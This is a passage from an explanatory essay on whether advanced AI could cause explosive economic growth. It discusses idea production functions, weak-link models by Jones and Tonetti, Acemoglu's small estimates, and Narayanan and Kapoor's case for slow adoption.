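Sceptics might also point to promised revolutions that never arrived, such as routine supersonic travel or electricity too cheap to meter. Those cases are good reasons to doubt that advanced AI will exist soon. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if it did, because these technologies failed before anyone could see their full effect on growth.

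A longer record does not avoid the problem. Roodman observes that his accelerating curve and Hanson's modes are both outside views, and that one could also take an outside view from the growth of bacteria. To choose among them, a forecaster needs some idea of why growth happened as it did. The past century's inventions gave researchers better tools, but people still had to do the research, and their numbers limited growth. The American record is a good guide if AI remains a tool like electricity or computers. But if AI could replace the researchers, the number of people would no longer limit research as it did in those earlier cases.

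A forecaster who is unsure which comparison is right can give some weight to each. If steady 2 percent growth has a 90 percent chance and the accelerating path in the earlier table has a 10 percent chance, the economy will most likely be about six times its current size after 90 years. But the weighted average of the two outcomes is about 15 times, and two thirds of that comes from the accelerating path. Roodman doesn't fully believe his own model, but he similarly concludes that even a small chance it is right makes extreme futures much more likely than they would seem from the American record alone.

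## How automating research and labour could speed up growth

The number of people limits how much an economy produces and how many new ideas it finds, because trained adults can't be manufactured the way machines can. Advanced AI might remove that limit. If machines did the work, a society could spend its output on more machines, which would produce more output. If machines also did the research, building more of them could produce more new ideas too. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, quotes the mathematician Irving J. Good, who wrote in 1966 that an ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines.

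In an ordinary factory, extra machines eventually stop helping because the workers have their hands full. Machines that need no workers would avoid this problem. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculated how cheap an artificial worker would have to be for an economy to grow by more than 30 percent a year without any new inventions:

cost of a worker ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7),

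where *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. If it invests a fifth, as Western countries have often done, an artificial worker can cost up to about $15,000. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess is that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ computer operations a second, and hardware that fast cost about $15,000 when Erdil and Besiroglu wrote. If the brain actually performs ten times as many, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would close a tenfold gap in a little over eight years.

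Erdil and Besiroglu do not strongly endorse this result. It assumes that AI software can match the brain's efficiency and that enormous orders for chips would not drive up their price. It also leaves out the cost of robot bodies, and an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000.

The general conclusion doesn't depend on those prices. Trammell and Korinek's review of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, found that fully automating production would greatly raise growth even if people still did all the research. Workers would receive a shrinking share of a rapidly growing total income, so wages could rise or fall.

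### How research effort turns into ideas

Economists describe research with an idea production function:

d*Q*/d*t* = *q* × *R*^*λ* × *Q*^*φ*.

*Q* is the stock of ideas, *R* is research effort, and *q* is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent *λ* measures how much adding researchers speeds up the discovery of new ideas. It is usually below one because some researchers duplicate each other's work. If *λ* is 0.75, twice as many researchers produce new ideas 68 percent faster. The exponent *φ* measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if existing ideas mainly serve as tools for finding new ones, and negative if their main effect is that the easy ideas have already been found.

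Dividing both sides by *Q* gives the growth rate of ideas:

*g* = *q* × *R*^*λ* / *Q*^(1 − *φ*).

If *φ* is below one, the growing stock of ideas drags the growth rate down, and only more research can hold it up. For *g* to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. If research effort grows only with the population, at a rate *n*, the top grows at *λn* and the bottom at (1 − *φ*)*g*, so

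*g* = *λn* / (1 − *φ*).

This is the formula that explained steady growth in the twentieth century, with an allowance for duplicated work. The return to research, *λ* / (1 − *φ*), is the percentage by which the stock of ideas eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets *λ* at 0.75 and *φ* at −1.4, which makes the return about 0.31. Research effort grew by roughly 4 percent a year between 1930 and 2015, so technology should have improved at a steady rate of about 1.25 percent a year.

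In the same source's next scenario, AI raises research effort fivefold every year, starting when AI contributes as much research as people do. After a decade, total factor productivity would be about 50 times as high, an increase that would take more than 300 years at the usual pace. Ideas still become harder to find in this calculation, but research effort grows so fast that this hardly matters.

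### Whether research can absorb that many researchers

Five multiplied by itself ten times is almost ten million, so the calculation assumes that a research community ten million times as large would still speed up by 68 percent whenever it doubled, just as a small one does. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible. More researchers help only if they can divide a problem into separate tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however many scientists there are. Even with such limits, according to the article, automating research would probably still produce a technological explosion, though perhaps a later one.

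The effect of more research on growth depends on the formula that relates them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a formula in which old ideas no longer make new ones harder to find, but the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of research effort. If effort were measured by the number of researchers, an increase from ten million to a hundred trillion would only double the growth rate. Nobody has observed a research community of that size, so we can't tell from past data which formula would apply. AI might also need fewer new experiments than people do, because it could search existing data for results that earlier researchers missed.

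### The condition for runaway growth

So far research effort has grown for reasons outside the equation. Now suppose that output can buy both research and the machines that do the work:

*Y* = *Q* × *K*^*d*.

*Y* is output and *K* is the stock of machines, including the ones that replace workers. The exponent *d* is the percentage by which output rises when *K* rises by 1 percent. Suppose that a fixed share of output pays for research, so *R* grows in step with *Y*, and that investors build machines fast enough for *K* to do the same. *Q* is then proportional to *Y*^(1 − *d*), and substituting this into the growth-rate formula gives

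growth rate of output = constant × *Y*^*b*, where *b* = *λ* − (1 − *φ*)(1 − *d*).

This is the equation that Roodman fitted to the history of world output. Growth speeds up as the economy gets larger if *b* is above zero, which is the case when

*λ* / (1 − *φ*) + *d* > 1.

An extra 1 percent of output buys 1 percent more machines, which raises output by *d* percent. It also buys 1 percent more research, which eventually raises output by *λ* / (1 − *φ*) percent. If the two effects add up to more than 1 percent, each round of growth is larger than the one before.

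The table follows two economies that both start out growing by 3 percent a year, with *λ* at 0.75 and *φ* at −1.4. They differ only in *d*.

| Years from now | Growth if *d* = 0.9 | Size (today = 1) | Growth if *d* = 0.6 | Size (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.3% | 2.0 | 2.7% | 1.8 |
| 40 | 7.7% | 6.4 | 2.4% | 2.9 |
| 60 | 37% | 135 | 2.2% | 4.6 |

In the first economy, the two effects add up to 1.21. Output would become infinite after about 65 years, so the equation must stop applying before then. In the second, they add up to 0.91, and growth keeps slowing but never stops.

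Erdil and Besiroglu take a return to research of 0.32 from the work of Bloom and colleagues, so *d* must be above 0.68 for runaway growth. There is reason to expect a higher figure, because duplicating every factory and every worker should double output, which would make *d* equal to one. Any positive return to research would then be enough for runaway growth.

That weakens the objection that ideas are getting harder to find. The figure of 0.32 already reflects this trend, and even if the true return were half as large, *d* would need to be only 0.84. The objection becomes serious if land or some other input that nobody can increase keeps *d* well below one.

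The condition also shows why automating research might not be enough by itself. If people still did the rest of the work, *d* would be about 0.4, the share of income that goes to capital, and the sum would be about 0.72. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that automated research would speed up the transformation but might not produce it alone. But these figures describe research across the whole American economy, and returns could be much higher in a particular field such as software.

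### From automation models to Davidson's 2021 report

Economists were working on such models well before the current AI boom. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least 200 years ago. They start from a model by Joseph Zeira in which output per person grows at

*g* / (1 − *α*),

where *g* is now the growth rate of technology and *α* is the importance of the tasks that machines do. If *g* is 1 percent, growth is 1.5 percent when *α* is one third, 3 percent when it is two thirds and 10 percent when it is nine tenths. Under full automation, with *α* equal to one, the formula has no finite answer.

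Zeira's model implies that growth should have risen throughout the past two centuries as machines took over more tasks. But American growth and capital's share of income were both fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues therefore built a model in which the tasks people still do are essential to production. In one version, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The economy approaches full automation, yet growth stays steady and labour still earns about two thirds of income. Essential human tasks can prevent explosive growth in the same way when AI automates research. They also describe a case in which AI slows growth, because rivals copy inventions so easily that people stop investing in new ones.

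In 2021, Davidson used models of this kind to check whether economics gave a good reason to dismiss a forecast by Cotra, who had estimated about an 80 percent chance that, by 2100, AI would make the world economy grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. Davidson concluded that economics did not, because AI systems could replace people in the old loop between population and ideas.

Davidson defined explosive growth as growth of at least 30 percent a year, which would double the world economy in under three years. He called such growth "plausible but far from certain" by 2100, but also considered stagnation highly plausible. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

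In the best survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. But the organisers had shown them growth figures only for the twentieth century and had not mentioned advanced AI.

### Nine objections and their numbers

Erdil and Besiroglu went further and tried to quantify the objections. They also defined explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, and examined three arguments for it and nine against. The arguments in favour are the feedback from research, the rapid multiplication of artificial workers, and a one-off jump in output if automation happens quickly. The table gives their main number for each objection and how likely they think the objection is to prevent explosive growth.

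| Objection | Main number | Will it prevent explosive growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation slows AI down | None for the length of the delay | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Room for about 100 times today's output | Unlikely |
| Automation takes too long | 30 to 40 years at the slowest | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable to use widely | Perhaps 25% of tasks stay human | Unlikely |
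| Research is harder than expected | *d* would have to be below 0.68 | Very unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Free online content added 0.03 points a year | Unlikely |
| People prefer human-made goods and services | Output still rises eightfold if 25% of tasks stay human | Very unlikely |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None | Very unlikely |
| Physics limits production | Energy for 1,000 to 10,000 times today's population | Very unlikely |

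The land figure is based on towns and other built-up areas covering only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. At 30 percent a year, an economy grows a hundredfold in less than 18 years, so explosive growth would be possible but short if land use never became more efficient. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate from past accelerations a 40 percent chance that some new bottleneck would appear before growth speeds up tenfold. They consider that figure too high because it ignores the specific evidence about AI.

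Machines and factories take time to build. Investors would have to expand the world's physical capital by around 30 percent a year, whereas China managed about 10 percent a year for a long period and about 15 percent at its fastest. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help double that record. They also found that delays of a few years between paying for new capacity and using it would reduce growth only slightly. But China could buy equipment that foreign companies already knew how to make, while an economy at the technological frontier would have to develop much of its own.

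Slow automation would spread the gains over more years. A ten-thousandfold increase in output over 80 years averages only 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think 80 years is implausibly long. They note that even by the highest estimate anyone has suggested, AI that can automate the whole economy would need about ten billion times as much training computation as AI that noticeably affects it. More spending, better chips and better software would all help to close that gap.

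Their case about regulation is less persuasive. They argue that restrictions would have to last for decades in most of the world, even as better software made AI cheaper to train. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers defeated the policy between the 1780s and the 1840s. That policy tried to stop foreigners from using technology that Britain itself welcomed. A rule that only human doctors may prescribe drugs is easier to enforce, because hospitals operate in public and can lose their licences. If many countries kept such rules for their own reasons, they could slow growth without a global agreement.

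Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even, although they consider each of nine objections to it unlikely to succeed. This is partly because the small chances add up. Suppose that "unlikely" means 15 percent and "very unlikely" means 5 percent. If the objections were independent, the chance that all nine failed would be only 36 percent. The true figure should be higher because the objections are not independent, as highly capable AI would help to overcome several of them at once.

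The paper's introduction gives about even odds that widespread automation will happen and lead to explosive growth this century. The discussion gives the same odds of explosive growth, but assumes that AI can do nearly all human work. Both estimates can be right only if such AI is almost certain to arrive by 2100. The conditional estimate is better supported, because the paper doesn't try to show when advanced AI will exist.

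### Epoch AI's simulation of the world economy

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) models in more detail how investment in AI raises economic growth, which in turn funds more investment. The model has three parts. The first turns spending on chips and research into computing power, adjusted for improvements in software. The second assumes that more computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks. The third combines people, AI, machines and natural resources to produce output, some of which pays for more AI. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest, with the aim of letting people consume as much as possible over time.

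In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that, with the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent when AI has automated 50 to 70 percent. Users can add three obstacles: AI companies that capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who cannot move to new jobs. With all three, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

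The model's near-term figures are hard to believe. Its default settings predict growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They also imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, 50 times the $500 billion committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. Potlogea and Ho suggest that society may be investing too little, but investors may know about obstacles the model leaves out.

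Epoch AI's GATE model leaves out some obvious obstacles to automation. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model assumes AI can replace people at every task without a body, so nobody has to build robots. The model does make it more expensive to expand computing power and other capital quickly, but it omits shortages of training data and laws that reserve some jobs, such as judging, for people.

GATE conservatively assumes that AI improves only chips and AI software, not medicine, materials or energy. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues explain that including those other improvements would often make output infinite, which their method cannot handle. GATE's rapid growth therefore comes almost entirely from adding more artificial workers. In such models, growth often levels off after full automation, so whether the acceleration continues depends on research.

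### When fields of research speed each other up

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies research across many sectors, where progress in one makes researchers in others more productive. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in software eventually leads to a further improvement of 0.8 percent in software and 0.3 percent in chips, and that a 1 percent improvement in chips leads to a further 0.8 percent in chips and 0.3 percent in software. In either field alone, progress would slow down, because each improvement would lead to a smaller one. But if both fields improve by 1 percent, each then improves by a further 1.1 percent (0.8 plus 0.3), and progress accelerates.

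Their model also includes financial feedback, since higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to become harder to find. This condition extends the one above to many sectors, and it means that growth can become explosive even if returns are low in every field.

In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. AI is still some way from doing all software research. Even Anthropic estimates that Claude led only about a quarter of its AI research and development in August 2026. The simulation also assumes that we can use past trends in AI progress to predict how much further software can improve, but programs might approach the best possible efficiency before the rest of the economy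 catches up.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not change the outcome if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. So if people kept doing some of those tasks for decades, an explosion might not happen even with high returns to research.

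## How the tasks machines cannot do hold growth back

Suppose AI could read all of a hospital's scans instantly and for free. Patients would still need nurses, surgeons and operating theatres, so the hospital would treat only slightly more of them. Surgery would be a weak link, an essential task that limits total output however well people or machines do the rest. Some economists expect weak links to keep growth close to its usual rate for decades, even if AI continues to improve quickly.

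In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because cold weather had made a rubber seal, called an O-ring, brittle. According to Conversable Economist, the accident partly inspired Kremer's 1993 O-ring model of economic development. Jones points out that ordinary products are vulnerable to single failures too. A company selling iPhones has to design, manufacture, market and retail them and support customers, and failing at any step can destroy much of the phones' value.

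Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti quantify this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They estimate how much automation has contributed to American growth since 1950, then simulate what happens if AI continues the process. They have revised the draft several times during 2026, and some of its results have changed substantially.

### What perfect automation would be worth

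The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti combine the output of many tasks, *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on, into total output:

*Y* = (*a*₁ × *Y*₁^(−*r*) + *a*₂ × *Y*₂^(−*r*) + …)^(−1/*r*), where *r* = (1 − *σ*) / *σ*.

The constants *a*₁ and *a*₂ reflect how important each task is. If *σ* is below one, *r* is positive, so a task's term shrinks to zero as its output becomes infinite. The other terms don't change, so total output stays finite.

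Each term's share of the sum equals the share of GDP that goes on that task. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP, those terms vanish and 1 − *s* of the sum is left. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*)).

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. If *σ* is 0.5, the exponent is one, and unlimited free software would multiply GDP by 1 / 0.98, a gain of about 2 percent.

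Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns a much larger share, half of all labour income or a third of GDP. At their preferred *σ* of 0.3, the formula gives 1.5^(3/7), or about 1.19, though the paper prints 1.18. So if AI did everything that people now do at a computer, infinitely well and at no cost, GDP would rise by only 19 percent, about as much as it does in nine years of ordinary 2 percent growth.

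If machines did 95 percent of all tasks perfectly, output would be 20^(3/7), or about 3.6 times as high. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining 5 percent. The results vary greatly with *σ*:

| *σ* | Software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 95% of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +11% | 2.1 times |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | 3.6 times |
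| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | 20 times |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% | 8,000 times |

These figures are low partly because the formula holds everything else fixed, so the accountants and programmers whose tasks are automated do not take up other work. If they all did, and this doubled the labour available for the tasks that still needed people, GDP would rise by 48 percent instead of 19, with *σ* at 0.3 and no new machines. In the 95 percent case, moving the entire workforce into the remaining tasks would raise output nearly fiftyfold, if everyone could do them equally well. Many people could not retrain as electricians or nurses, so the true gain would lie in between.

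The history of computers is good evidence that *σ* is below one. If computing could easily substitute for other tasks, businesses would have spent a growing share of their budgets on it as it became cheaper. Instead, the share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent.

Studies of how easily machines replace workers usually find elasticities between about 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits for *σ*, because part of the substitution that the studies measure comes from firms handing whole tasks to machines, which their model counts separately as automation.

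### How much of past growth came from automation

No official statistics measure the share of tasks that machines perform. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry, such as attaching tyres in a car factory. Each task had to exist throughout the period and be something people could do. They then asked the tool to estimate how much of each task machines performed in different decades, and averaged the answers.

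On this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti combine this rate with official figures for output, wages and capital to split up TFP growth:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead.

The baseline is growth from people improving at their tasks and from other sources. Machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people. For private business, the figures in percent a year are roughly

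1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6.

Almost all the growth therefore came from machines improving. In this model, replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to growth at first, because a firm does so only when the machine has become just as cheap. The gain builds up over the following decades, as the machine keeps getting better while a person doing the same task would hardly improve.

Jones and Tonetti then estimate that American business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth up to 2023 if machines had improved just as fast but firms could have used them only for the tasks machines already did in 1950. Those tasks would have become so cheap that firms spent hardly anything on them, and making them cheaper still would have barely raised productivity. Growth continued because firms kept finding new tasks for machines to do.

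Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT to estimate automation a "heroic measurement", and their results depend heavily on it. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, machines' lead over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, leaving most of the growth unexplained. The estimate could also depend on how finely ChatGPT divides the work. A list that split management into twenty tasks would show much less automation than one that counted it as a single task.

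The choice of *σ* matters less here. The lost growth is at least 57 percent if *σ* is 0.1 and 134 percent if it is 0.5. A loss above 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen. So the claim that most growth came from automating more tasks holds across a wide range of elasticities, but it still needs better historical data.

### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add the feedback between output and research, which they call a flywheel. In their version, new ideas also let machines take over more tasks.

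In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern in which machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent, a gain that a government could easily attribute to luck rather than AI.

In the second simulation, the whole economy behaves as the computer industry has since 1987. Machines improve 9.5 percentage points faster than people, and growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In Jones's slides from May, growth in this scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040.

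Both simulations are extremes, and Jones and Tonetti expect something in between. The fast one starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about double the actual American rate, so the economy as a whole was evidently not behaving like the computer industry when the simulation began. Even in this simulation, the remaining weak links take about 40 years to stop mattering, which counts against forecasts that a breakthrough in AI will transform the economy within a year or two.

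### What happens to the last human tasks

The distant future depends on whether people always remain essential to some tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities:

| Tasks that still need people | Share of income that goes to capital | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None after a certain date | Rises to 100% | Explodes |
| A few, permanently | Falls to zero | Falls towards 0.5% a year |
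| Ever fewer, but never none | Stays a little above a third | Keeps accelerating |

Jones and Tonetti suggest that machines may be unable to do some work for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If such tasks always needed people, growth would eventually depend on how fast people improved at them. Jones and Tonetti chose a rate of 0.5 percent a year by introspection. The people who did this work would earn nearly all the income, because everything else would be almost free.

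When human tasks dwindle without ever disappearing, the long-run growth rate is

*g* = *Φ* × *n* / (1 − *Φ*),

where *n* is population growth and *Φ* measures how strongly the flywheel turns extra output into further output. If *Φ* is above one, growth explodes. The historical pattern gives a *Φ* of 0.95, which with population growth of 1 percent a year means eventual growth of 19 percent a year. So even the cautious simulation ends in growth almost ten times as fast as today's, unless some tasks need people permanently. It takes a very long time to get there because *Φ* is so close to one.

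That result also assumes that the population grows forever. If it stopped growing, as the United Nations expects this century, the same formula would give no growth in the very long run. If *Φ* were even slightly above one, growth would no longer depend on a growing population. In Jones and Tonetti's slides from January, which set *σ* at 0.5, *Φ* was 1.4 and growth exploded even without a growing population.

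If the historical pattern continues, the three futures will look almost identical for the next 75 years. A forecaster in 2090 might still be unable to tell from growth figures whether the economy was heading for explosive growth or near-stagnation. *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, says full automation would take about two centuries to produce infinite income. That might give humanity time to deal with inequality and the dangers of AI.

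This supports the claim that AI must either stall or transform society, but only over the very long run. The claim leaves out a possibility that Jones and Tonetti describe for the next few decades, in which AI keeps improving while growth stays between 2 and 3 percent. Someone forecasting pensions to 2100 would have little reason to change their growth assumption.

Jobs could still change. According to Jones, there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more, even though the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that year that hospitals should stop training them. Radiologists do more than read scans, so automating that part of the job can make the rest more valuable. If driving is automated, a driver whose whole job is driving has no other tasks that could become more valuable.

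Jones also argues that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while speeding up its risks, because damage to a single link can stop everything that depends on it. A criminal who used AI to hack the payments system could halt trade within hours, although the same AI might need decades to double national income. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, so the slow growth he describes still allows large changes.

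### Small and large estimates for the next decade

Some economists predict small effects without relying on weak links. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024, uses a rule known as Hulten's theorem:

gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains that Acemoglu takes from earlier studies the figure that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, and counts only 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks within ten years. He estimates that AI will raise productivity growth by 0.06 to 0.07 percentage points a year, which adds up to about 0.65 percent over a decade. That implies an average cost saving of about 14 percent on those tasks, since 14 percent of 4.6 percent is about 0.65 percent.

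Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, apply the same formula to different evidence. Jones and Tonetti report their estimate as about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's. AI would have that effect if, for example, it cut costs by 28 percent on a quarter of all tasks. Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with past technological revolutions and estimated 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

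A later calculation based on how people use Anthropic's model Claude puts the gain at 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, according to *AI Economics* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in a high figure, and people may use Claude mainly for the tasks where it helps most. But Acemoglu's inputs come from studies of AI far less capable than the systems of 2026, so the larger estimates now seem closer to the truth.

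*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could raise output. His formula is suited to modest savings on a known set of tasks. Neither it nor Aghion and Bunel's version predicts what happens if AI takes over most work or most research. Even the highest of these estimates, 1.8 percentage points, would raise growth per person to just under 4 percent a year, far short of explosive growth.

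### Would σ stay the same?

Jones and Tonetti have changed their value of *σ* during 2026. In their January slides they used 0.5, which implied that perfectly automating cognitive work would raise GDP by 50 percent. In March they used 0.3, which cut the gain to 19 percent, and in a later version they used 0.2. Conversable Economist reports the same 19 percent gain from replacing all cognitive work, citing Jones's published essay. But in the essay Jones counts this work as half of the economy's inputs instead of a third, and the result matches a *σ* of 0.2.

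The simulated path for the next few decades changed much less. Continuing the historical pattern raised income in 2060 to 19 percent above its trend in the January version and 13 percent in the March version. Both versions start from the same slow growth of the past 70 years, so neither can depart from it quickly. Doubts about *σ* therefore matter more for what AI could do if it took over a large part of the economy at once.

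Past estimates of *σ* describe how firms replaced workers with machines that could do only particular tasks. AI might instead let a firm reorganise its work so that it no longer needs the weak link. Online booking, for example, made the conversation with a travel agent unnecessary, so airlines did not have to build a machine that could chat with customers. The model assumes that every task on its list remains essential for ever and that new technology can only provide a better way of doing it.

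*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), by Dominic Coey, makes a related objection. In the model, new ideas improve productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, but in practice a company that spent most of its money on one bottleneck would pay researchers to work on it. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a similar response. When every task is essential, capital flows towards the tasks for which machines have the least data, and automation keeps spreading. This makes a permanent bottleneck less likely, although spending money on research does not guarantee a solution.

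Coey also questions whether research would work as it did before AI. Jones and Tonetti set *φ*, the exponent on existing ideas in the idea production function, at −2. If AI helped scientists find and combine old results, *φ* might rise. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, an increase to about −1.85 would be enough to move the historical pattern past the point where growth explodes, and an increase to −1 would raise *Φ* from 0.95 to about 1.4.

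Coey also objects that the model treats people and machines as substitutes in each task, so a better computer never makes anyone better at work that still needs a person. But an electrician with an AI assistant might find faults faster. If such help raised people's productivity on the remaining human tasks by 2 percent a year, growth in the scenario where some tasks always need people would settle at roughly today's rate instead of 0.5 percent. That would make near-continuity more plausible in the long run, even though Coey offers the objection in support of faster growth.

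Coey admits that suggesting changes is much easier than building a model that includes them. His objections show that Jones and Tonetti's results depend on assumptions that AI could overturn, but they don't show how much faster growth would be if it did.

### Would automation keep its old pace?

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak at a conference, thinks the rate of automation matters more than *σ* and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, more than double the rate in Jones's fastest scenario. The historical data cover machines built for one purpose at a time, and they end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn many different jobs. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to match a typical worker by about 2030. The remaining weak links would then mostly be things like energy rather than human labour.

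This seems right about the structure of the disagreement. Once machines could do every essential task, the slow improvement of people would no longer limit growth, even if *σ* were low. Energy could still hold growth back, but machines can build power stations. The date for robots is much more doubtful, given how long self-driving cars have taken. Progress in software is also weak evidence of how quickly factories can produce hundreds of millions of durable, affordable robot bodies.

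In the cautious simulation, advanced AI is still decades away. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. If machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, they would need about 40 years to automate half of what people do now. Advanced AI, which can do most of that work, would therefore arrive in the 2060s, or a little earlier because automation speeds up in the simulation. Growth stays near 2 percent partly because AI replaces people so slowly.

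For AI to take over half of today's human tasks by 2036, the rate of automation would have to be almost 7 percent a year, compared with about 4 percent in the computer industry. The faster rate is outside the range that Jones and Tonetti simulate, so their result of 2.5 percent growth in 2075 does not apply to this scenario.

If AI automated office work and robots lagged far behind, weak links could still keep growth well short of an explosion. Suppose AI did all cognitive work by 2036, and everyone who lost such a job moved into work that still needed people. The 48 percent gain calculated above, spread over ten years, would add about four percentage points to annual growth. The boom would then fade unless robots, or the ideas AI produced, began to relieve the remaining shortages. Half of the labour force would have changed occupation in those ten years, a much faster shift than the earlier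 one out of farming.

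## How fast AI would spread through the economy

How quickly machines take over human work depends on what AI can do and how fast people adopt it. The best-known case for slow adoption is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades.

*AI as Normal Technology* uses "normal" in a sense that includes even electricity and the internet, and offers its title as a description, a prediction and a prescription. It describes today's AI as a tool, not a humanlike intelligence. It predicts that institutions will absorb AI slowly and unevenly, as they absorbed earlier inventions. It also argues that people should stay in control of AI, and that this requires no drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

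### From the laboratory to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor start from an older theory in which a technology passes from invention to innovation, when somebody turns it into a useful product, and then to diffusion. They split diffusion in two, because people can learn to use a product long before employers and governments adjust to it. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, lists what slows each stage:

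| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials comparing people with and without it | Unreliability, and the last details of each application |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time and safety |
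| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence about the later stages. AI can pass the bar exam, but as Narayanan points out, a lawyer's job isn't to answer exam questions.

Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes could do serious harm. The essay gives the example of a tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor also compiled about 50 cases where machine learning was used to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

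Slow adoption can also hold back the technology. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. A chess program can play itself millions of times in a few hours, but an untested car can't safely practice that way on real roads. Developers of self-driving cars had to put slightly better cars on slightly harder roads, collect the data and repeat.

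Other obstacles have nothing to do with AI. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. They have also found that AI tends to speed up steps that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation holds up the rest. Some of the gains also cancel out. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file twice as many documents, neither is better off.

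### Human work and superintelligence

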